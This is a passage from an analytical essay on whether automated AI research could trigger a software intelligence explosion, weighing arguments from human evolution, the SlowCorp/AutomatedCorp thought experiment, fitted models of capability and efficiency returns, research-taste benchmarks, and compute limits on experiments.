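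The example doesn't prove that more workers can never make up for lower quality. Students learn, and after ten years some would be excellent researchers. A model that doesn't learn from its work is closer to Tadepalli's picture than a real class of students would be.

### People and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for the value of better minds compares people with chimpanzees. People have been to the moon and chimpanzees haven't, although a human brain is only about four times as large. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference comes from better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information. He reasons that if size were the main cause, evolution could have enlarged the brains of our ape-like ancestors much sooner, because an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection pressure.

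Yudkowsky concludes that, at least up to the human level, greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each successive improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last. Natural selection has no foresight and works by keeping useful accidents. He argues that if it could still keep improving brains at a fairly steady pace, researchers who use each improvement to get better at finding the next should progress much faster.

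Further evidence comes from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total in humans. A body that uses less energy on its brain has more for other things, such as its immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and additional thinking were nearly useless, evolution would tend to shrink the brain and redirect the saved energy. But our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved. More efficient brains must therefore have made it worthwhile to use even more energy on thinking, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

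Yudkowsky acknowledges that this argument shows returns to thinking were substantial during human evolution, but not how large they were. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection for larger brains has probably been weak in the recent past. Evolution also selects for surviving offspring, which are a poor measure of scientific ability, since even the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child.

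Maxwell replied to an earlier version of the comparison, in which Yudkowsky wrote that human brains can build toys "a thousand times as neat" as those of chimpanzees. Maxwell pointed out that hunter-gatherers can't build such toys either. They have the same brains as modern engineers but not the same education, and some may not be able to count. Apes have also done interesting things when people educated them. Culture may therefore explain much of what looks like a difference between brains.

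The brains also differ in several ways. Maxwell lists mental algorithms, processing speed, the amount of brain devoted to abstract thought, the density and connections of neurons, the inclination to reason deliberately, and the extra calories made available by cooking. He suspects that such factors multiply. If six of them each improved 1.5-fold, intelligence would rise about 11-fold, but improving the algorithms alone would raise it only 1.5-fold. Evolution could improve all six, whereas an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. Maxwell therefore doubts that human evolution tells us much about how easy software improvements will be.

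This is a good reply to anyone using the chimpanzee comparison to predict a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed by definition. It is weaker against the broader claim that better minds are enormously valuable, because AI companies also add hardware. The earlier commenters used chickens to make that broader claim without relying on any theory of evolution.

### Whether the gain can happen twice

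Culture further complicates the comparison between people and chimpanzees. Once people could speak and write, each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. Perhaps a slightly better brain was enough to make that possible, and nearly all progress since has come from accumulated knowledge. If so, the gap between the two species mostly reflects a threshold that can be crossed only once, and an equal improvement on our brains would not produce a comparable leap.

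Yudkowsky himself develops this objection at length. A chimpanzee with perfect access to other chimpanzees' knowledge would probably never understand linear algebra, so communication can't explain the whole gap. People may also have barely crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge, since they transfer it slowly through speech and writing, while AI systems could copy skills directly. But the first small step may have been worth more than all the later ones together. In his example, a thousand minds that pass on 1% of their thinking could outperform a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything might still do worse than a hundred million that pass on 1%.

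Yudkowsky also considers whether people have crossed a threshold of general intelligence, beyond which a mind can understand anything understandable. The argument for this is that a patient, immortal person could in principle use pencil and paper to simulate any computer, including one that simulates von Neumann. He answers that a person who did this without understanding linear algebra still wouldn't understand it afterwards, and any understanding would be on the paper. We therefore can infer little about what a mind can grasp in practice from its theoretical ability to compute anything.

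He is willing to believe that humans have crossed important thresholds, but very sceptical that these were the last, since people can't rewrite their own mental software or reason through a billion steps without an error. That is a reasonable guess about what is possible, but a forecaster can't infer from it whether the next threshold is near, or whether a somewhat better language model would cross it. Language models also already have much of the benefit of accumulated culture, because they train on the written record.

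### Tools, institutions and one number for intelligence

Sceptics go further and question how much of human achievement comes from minds at all. Magnus Vinding's *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools, knowledge and cooperation among many people. An ordinary engineer can design part of a computer because other people supply the instruments, the materials and a century of physics, whereas a brilliant person alone on an island could not build one. In the labourer analogy, a lever or a crane usually moves the stone, and the labourer's strength hardly matters when there is a crane.

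This is a serious objection to the idea of a single mind improving itself in isolation. It is weaker against an AI developed inside a large company, which starts with the company's code, experimental records and chips, and can use the same tools as the staff. Some of those tools, such as simulators and test software, are programs that a better AI could improve. Others, such as chip factories, are not programs, and better thinking can only change how well people and machines use them.

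The physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, because "we already have billions of humans". A response in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that digital minds have advantages people lack: they can run faster, copy themselves and share the same goals. This response doesn't claim that digital minds think better than people, so someone can expect AI to transform research without taking a position on raw intelligence, if speed and coordinated numbers are enough.

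It is also unclear whether "general intelligence" is a single quantity that can be increased. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources behind it. Computing power has increased exponentially for decades, while computers' performance at tasks such as chess has risen roughly linearly. But this comparison depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear progress in rating is therefore exponential progress in odds, and neither scale measures intelligence itself.

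Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends the concept of intelligence by analogy to physical strength. Alexander argues that it is useful to call one person stronger than another because people who are good at lifting also tend to be good at gripping and wrestling, even though no single substance called strength underlies these abilities. Mental abilities are correlated about as strongly. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the strength of a person's two hands.

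A correlation of 0.72 still allows a person's abilities to be quite uneven. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average in mathematics, higher than about 98% of people, will on average score 1.4 standard deviations above average on the verbal test, higher than about 93%. Alexander gives the example of Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test. That is very high, but presumably lower than the scores of some professors who could never have beaten him at chess.

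To improve itself, an AI needs only enough of the relevant ability to obtain more of it. Alexander compares this to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and that person can then become stronger still. He uses the analogy to argue that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. Whether one happens in practice depends on how many such opportunities for improvement exist and how much harder each is to reach than the last.

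Correlations among people also don't guarantee that an AI's abilities will rise together. People share a body plan and much of their education, while developers can train a model intensively on whatever they can score automatically. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence, because an AI could become much better at improving benchmark scores while gaining little in fields where nobody knows how to score the work. Recursive self-improvement doesn't need excellence in every field, but it does need the abilities that are bottlenecks in AI research. If research taste is one of them, better coding won't make up for poor taste.

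### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland try to turn such general considerations into a number. They ask readers to imagine making an AI company's staff much slower and worse, and then to apply the same intuition to making staff much faster and better. The three companies they compare have the same total computing budget, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

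| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to | NormalCorp with a fifth of the staff, working 50 times slower, and no exceptional researchers | A future frontier AI company | A future company with fully automated AI research |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
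| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think and work 50 times as fast as people. A factor of three in that speedup comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that running these researchers takes a fifth of the company's computing power.

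They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks, a tenth of its year, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Making the staff faster, more numerous and better would thus speed up progress at least tenfold. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp in similar ways, with an even larger increase in numbers, so it should also be at least ten times faster, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely slowed, but that AutomatedCorp would be hardly faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why improving the workforce stops helping just above today's level.

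Greenblatt and Lifland raise the number of staff only fivefold in the first step and 50-fold in the second, to account for larger teams being harder to use. With λ at 0.7, five times as many people speed up progress 3.1 times. With λ at a much more pessimistic 0.3, fifty times as many speed it up 3.2 times. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AutomatedCorp has solved the problem of copies that all think alike. One reader thought the difficulty of dividing research made a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that even at λ = 0.4, the extra workers would add substantially to the 50-fold increase in speed already in the scenario.

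### Why slowing down and speeding up may differ

Greenblatt and Lifland use wheat, which needs both land and water, to illustrate why losing much of an input might matter more than gaining a lot of it. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water will lose most of its crop, but a farm that already has enough will gain little from a hundred times as much. AI companies may likewise have balanced their spending between staff and chips. SlowCorp would then have too few staff to use its chips, and AutomatedCorp would have too few chips for its staff.

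The formula for σ, the elasticity of substitution, shows how much this matters. The table starts with equally weighted labour and computing power, then divides or multiplies effective labour by 100 while holding computing power fixed.

| σ | Slowdown with a hundredth of the labour | Speedup with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 19-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
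| 2 | 3.3-fold | 30-fold |

The two effects are equal only at σ = 1. Someone who believes that σ is 0.5 can therefore expect, without contradiction, that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only about twice as fast as NormalCorp. The thought experiment exposes this assumption about σ but can't show that it is wrong.

Differences in computing budgets may lead people's intuitions astray. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100-years for every year of a researcher's work, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one. It is easy to imagine researchers with a few thousand chips each wanting more time to think, but harder to say what 200,000 outstanding researchers would do with an average of one chip each.

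Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the asymmetry is large. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making either labour or chips useless, so they see no reason to think today's ratio is special. They also imagine aliens who resemble us but work 50 times slower and have no researchers above our median. To these aliens, our NormalCorp would seem as astonishing as the automated company seems to us. The aliens could use the wheat argument to dismiss NormalCorp, but by Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate they would be badly wrong.

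The alien analogy is a good reason not to assume that diminishing returns begin exactly at our level. But even if the aliens would gain a lot from reaching our level, we might gain less from the next step, because returns could have diminished gradually all along. The growth in computing power is also weaker evidence than it seems. As one reader pointed out, larger models need larger experiments, so the number of experiments close to the size of the best models may not have grown nearly as much as computing power has.

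The comparison is also difficult because the companies differ in how long their chips can run as well as in their staff. SlowCorp has only a week, which is shorter than a normal large training run. AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one run with 50,000 chips. In reality, it would have to fit that run into a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the training can be spread over that many. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp's 50 times slower.

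One reader couldn't ignore it and suggested a version in which all the companies have 50 years and 200,000 chips, but SlowCorp's staff work only 200 hours in total, spread evenly over the 50 years. The reader expected this company to achieve much more than the original SlowCorp, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. If so, part of the tenfold gap comes from having to do the computing within a week and shouldn't count as a benefit of better labour. Slow data collection and deliveries raise the same problem. Greenblatt replied that these make little difference to AI progress over about a year.

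Another reader objected that SlowCorp would fail mainly because it had inherited methods designed for a different ratio of labour to chips. A company that had always had so few researchers and so many chips would have automated its search for good training settings, developed training runs that finish in a day, and perhaps discovered a year or two earlier the value of letting models think for longer. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but not by as much. That company is the fair comparison, but the reader had no idea how well it would do.

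This last objection is hard to answer by argument. The industry's success in coping with a ten-million-fold increase in computing power doesn't fully answer it, because the increase took 13 years and companies adapted along the way. AutomatedCorp has an advantage over SlowCorp because its researchers have 50 working years to adapt. But if the adapted SlowCorp is only three times slower than NormalCorp, the original argument supports a speedup of about three, not ten.

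The quality of AutomatedCorp's staff is also an assumption. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches people at AI research, it will think faster and run as more copies, but will generalise less well and need more examples to learn. Such an AI might match a human laboratory's total output without equalling the laboratory's best researchers at work that depends on judgement. Greenblatt and Lifland describe a somewhat later point, after costs have fallen, and acknowledge that the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower.

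### Counting a smarter AI as many ordinary ones

The same problem appears in a forecast of a software intelligence explosion by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their model represents an AI becoming more capable as more researchers working in parallel. One reader objected that nobody has data on researchers far more capable than people. Within months of automation, the best AI might produce advances that no number of human researchers could make in the same time. For example, a person who had memorised and understood the entire internet would probably see many easy discoveries that everyone else has missed.

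Davidson agreed that better minds, rather than more copies, would probably drive most of the progress. He defended the conversion as a chain of small steps. Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more productive speeds up progress 1.5-fold, as does tripling their number. The model assumes that each further standard deviation brings another 1.5-fold speedup. A mind that speeds up progress tenfold is then nearly six standard deviations better and counts as about 500 ordinary researchers, even if 500 real ones could never match it.

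The model therefore assumes that ability converts into copies and that copies remain useful however many there are. Davidson acknowledged that both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes the errors roughly cancel, because most of these "copies" actually stand for greater ability. This defence works as long as each improvement in ability keeps helping by the same proportion. That assumption might be too pessimistic if an AI smarter than anyone finds many easy discoveries that humans have missed, or too optimistic if experiments limit progress, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for results.

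A forecast that reports only "equivalent researchers" also hides which limits apply. Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once gives reason to expect little from the 500th ordinary copy, but not from a smarter one, which adds no extra people to coordinate. A laboratory might also face the opposite limit, where it can run many more copies but can't make them any smarter.

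Even the size of the first step is uncertain. Davidson's model assumed that a tenfold increase in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power, would make researchers' progress four times as fast. When he recalculated the figure from a survey of laboratory staff and an estimate by Greenblatt, he got 2.2. The difference compounds, so after three tenfold increases progress would be 64 times as fast with the first figure and about 11 times as fast with the second.

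### From intuition to measurement

The stone refutes the claim that enough weak workers can always replace a strong one, and the lever refutes the claim that only stronger workers can move the stone. But neither analogy shows how much of a laboratory's work is like lifting a stone. That share may also shrink, because each time someone finds a reliable way to check a research judgement, more of the work becomes like carrying bricks, which many weak workers can divide among themselves.

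Greenblatt and Lifland themselves doubt that anyone can become confident about the effects of better labour without experiments that vary its quality. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes several, including randomly assigned computing budgets, studies at different scales, and tests that separate the contribution of data from that of better algorithms. To compare the effects of more, faster and better researchers, a laboratory would also have to vary the number of agents, their speed and the model they use, one at a time, while giving every team the same chips for experiments.

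A laboratory could already run half of the slow-corporation thought experiment, because making researchers worse is easy. It could give one group of agents an older model, make a second group wait before each decision, and cut a third group to one-fifth of its size. If progress falls much more when labour is halved than it rises when labour is doubled, σ is probably below 1 and AutomatedCorp would make less progress than expected. The groups would need time to adapt their methods before the comparison, or the experiment would repeat SlowCorp's main flaw.

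## Measuring what more copies and better models contribute

Until laboratories publish such experiments, researchers have to infer the separate effects of more copies and better models from past progress and benchmarks. In October 2026, Tadepalli fitted a model of AI research to data on past progress.

### Why neither is enough alone

In this model, AI research consists of many complementary tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do. The laboratory has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers, and it assigns both to the tasks where they help most. Improving efficiency works like adding AI researchers, because the same chips then do more research.

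Let L be the staff, X the amount of AI labour in staff-equivalents, and α the share of tasks AI can do. Research effort is then:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If there is too little AI labour to give an automated task as much work as the others get, people help with it, and research effort is L + X. The table uses σ = 0.5 and compares research effort with what the staff would achieve alone.

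| AI labour relative to staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing its labour a thousandfold doubles research effort, from 2 to 4. The human-only tasks cap research effort at L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), so gains from efficiency alone stall. As σ approaches 0, this cap becomes the limit in Amdahl's law.

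Increasing capability alone stops raising research effort for a different reason. If AI supplies only as much labour as the staff, research effort stays at 2 whether AI can do 50% or 99% of the tasks. At 99%, the same chips have to cover nearly all of the tasks instead of half, and however capable the AI is, the total work can't exceed what people and AI can supply together.

To turn this into a model of the loop, Tadepalli lets both depend on A, which here stands for the general level of AI technology. AI labour rises as A^η, and the human-only share of tasks falls as A^(−μ). Putting these into the growth equation, with λ and β as before, gives two returns:

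efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. With fixed chips and staff, progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly it accelerates.

In this model, there are always some tasks that only humans can do, but growth can still explode if their share shrinks quickly enough. So the fact that AI can't do a particular task today is weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

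### Fitting the model to past progress

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency here refers to the cost of running models rather than training them. The main source is an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms made it 3.2 times cheaper each year to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because this estimate comes from a few open-weight models over a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates based on training. The average is a 2.5-fold improvement a year, or 1.33 doublings. Research inputs, measured by staff at frontier companies, grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

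The estimated returns are so close to 1 that defensible changes to the inputs move them to either side. One of the training estimates, 2.6-fold over 11 years, counts only improvements that help equally at any scale. Dropping that estimate raises the returns to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input, which Tadepalli treats as an upper limit for input growth, lowers them to 0.80.

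Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. The calculation assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It also requires the distribution of research work across tasks of different lengths.

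For that distribution, Tadepalli uses the time people took on tasks from METR's own tests. Among tasks longer than four hours, each doubling of task length cuts the share of work-hours spent on even longer tasks by about 60%. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If half of the work is still beyond AI, one doubling reduces that to 20%, a second to 8% and a third to 3%.

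METR found that AI time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and counts only that share, because more computing power can't contribute to a software intelligence explosion. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling on research effort doubles about 4.3 times a year. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of research inputs gives capability returns of about 3.45.

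Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind this figure took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR had put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The calculation therefore depends on the distribution at task lengths where few measurements exist. If Tadepalli includes tasks longer than one hour in the fit, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4.

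The assumption that a task's length measures its difficulty is just as doubtful in some cases. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a line of work is a dead end. A measure based on length would count that decision as automated long ago, even if AI makes it poorly.

To account for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli drew all six at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence.

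| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only capability returns did in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress would be the most useful input to measure. It would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth had one.

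Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws from chosen ranges, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Some of the data also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The model doesn't treat experimental compute as a separate requirement, so a laboratory could satisfy both conditions and still have to wait for chips to test its ideas.

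Within a single task, quantity can still substitute for quality, so the objection about Radford and the students still applies on a smaller scale. If choosing a research direction is one task, enough mediocre choices equal one brilliant choice. An AI with better judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient AI, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

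### Taste as a multiplier on experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results once someone has chosen the problem, which is one part of research taste. To separate this skill from coding ability, the test had the model describe experiments in words while a second model, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight problems covered work such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The problems are secret, but in an example that isn't part of the test, the model must select the best 500 million tokens for training a small model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

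Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. A model that reaches the same score as the experts with half the computing power has a compute multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best human result.

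| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since then, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, including the chip, while the experts cost $9,123.

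The final results show no such acceleration. They have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 they improved by only 13% while the compute multiplier nearly tripled. Both measures are correct. Newer models reach a good solution much sooner, but their final solutions are not much better. For self-improvement, the time saved benefits a laboratory only if it has other problems to work on.

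The models' approaches also give reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the final submissions by how they related to published work. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, a few changed a method's structure, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent one either, so this result reflects the limits of 40-hour problems as much as those of AI. The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting a small gain, which the models rarely did.

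The problems also gave the models a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, and they might have done worse too.

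### What the multiplier does to forecasts

Forecasters had previously set the growth of research taste by judgement, as in the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in December 2025. In some of its simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, which they call a taste-only singularity. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whereas the multiplier on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

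Substituting that figure raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments, and that a rate measured on single chips applies to frontier research. The 88% also calls for caution because the 95% interval for the new figure, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes the older value of 8.

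The same measurement bears on a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They found that AI research has to become at least 15% more productive per ECI point for the loop to sustain itself, and estimated the actual gain at 9%. Their estimate left out taste. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points also makes experiments about 15% more productive per point. In a fully automated laboratory, adding this effect would be enough to sustain the loop over most of their range for the value of better researchers.

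The result is much weaker while some research spending still goes to people. If their share is a third, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the total. Experiments already use most of the computing power at frontier companies, so by this calculation people's share of the budget would have to fall below a third before better research taste could make the loop self-sustaining.

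### Judging a direction before the results arrive

Anthropic compared AI and human decisions in real research. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction while using Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The sessions ran from January to March 2026. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

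Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice, so the 64% figure does not show that Claude generally decides better than its researchers. A fair test would also include the many steps the researchers got right. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model faced the same moments, although a judge from the same model family may share their preferences.

In another experiment, agents based on Claude investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week and recovered 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

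Models do much worse when they have to judge whole research proposals in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Almost every model was within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

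Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, keeping only judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A low score therefore shows that a model's preferences differ from those of experts, who may themselves be wrong about which research would succeed.

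Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts on TasteVal but scored near chance on TASTE, so the difference comes from the tasks rather than the choice of models. On TasteVal, a model can try an idea, see the score within hours and change course, so a bad first guess uses up only part of the budget. On TASTE, it has one chance to judge a plan that nobody has carried out, and its answer is graded against human opinion. The results are compatible because a model can be very good at learning from experiments without being able to tell which research programme is worth experimenting on.

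*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar difference in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions.

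In a test on AI research itself, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers pursued but did much worse on concrete approaches, nearly the opposite of the earlier pattern. Resemblance to later papers is an imperfect standard, because a better approach that nobody tried would count as a failure. The models also couldn't run anything, so they got no feedback, which may matter more than whether a decision is strategic or tactical.

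If so, weak judgement matters little when a laboratory can test an idea on one chip overnight, because an AI can try several ideas. It matters much more when the only convincing test is a large training run. Judging ideas better before testing them would then be very valuable, but TASTE provides little evidence that this ability is improving as quickly as the skills TasteVal measures.

### Training more or running longer

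Developers can also partly choose between better models and more AI labour, because they can use computing power for either. They can train a model for longer, or let an existing one run longer on each task by thinking at length or making several attempts. They can also train a small model far beyond the usual amount so that it does the same work with less computing power. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied this tradeoff in 2023 and, according to Tadepalli, estimated that cutting the computing power needed to run a model tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training.

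If the factor is 10, a tenfold increase in training offsets a tenfold fall in running costs, and a developer minimizes its total bill by spending equal amounts on training and running. If the factor is 100, it minimizes the bill by spending twice as much on running as on training. A laboratory that intends to run an enormous number of AI researchers should therefore spend more on training its model than one that needs it for a few difficult tasks.

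This exchange makes efficiency harder to measure. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, and part from developers spending more on training to make their models cheaper to run. Neither would continue as it has if the stock of chips were fixed, which is why Tadepalli's 3.2-fold figure is so much lower.

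In TasteVal, a newer study, Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much Opus 5.0 reasoned about its experiments. The model's compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at the highest. They then made it keep reasoning while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or received the result. It began to make numerical predictions of results, decide in advance when to abandon an experiment, and search the literature more widely.

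The additional thinking made the older model 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. It was worth about six weeks of progress at the recent rate and raised the total cost by 53%. The newer Opus 5.5 did about as well for less money. This suggests that extra running time can substitute for a somewhat better model, at a higher cost. It doesn't directly update the 2023 exchange rate, since Opus 5.5 may differ from its predecessor in much more than the amount of training.

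That price looks high partly because the experiments were cheap. Forty hours on one H100 cost about $100, less than the models' thinking and coding cost. Forty hours on a thousand chips would cost $100,000. If additional thinking still made experiments 1.38 times as efficient at that scale, it would save about $28,000 in chip time and use at most a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens.

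## Computing power for experiments

Extra thinking can make experiments more productive, but a model still has to run them. Nobody can work out from theory alone how a network with billions of parameters will behave after training, so a lab usually has to train one to find out. Every trial uses chips, so the supply of chips limits how many ideas a lab can test.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers limited computing power for experiments the best objection to such an explosion. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could choose the best possible experiments and run them without wasting computing power, but beyond that point more thinking wouldn't help. And because ideas get harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

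Estimates from other industries make the objection look strong. One study of American manufacturing puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at 0.7. If σ were the same for AI research, with labour and computing power equally weighted, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up the research only five- or sixfold. Davidson doubts that such estimates apply. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, while automation could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Finally, they tend to be higher over longer periods because factories reorganise around whatever is plentiful.

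### Where the chips go

AI companies' spending suggests that they consider experiments very important. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for its users. These figures are approximate because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the rest of the year.

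*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. At all three, final training runs made up a small share of R&D compute spending.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
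| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

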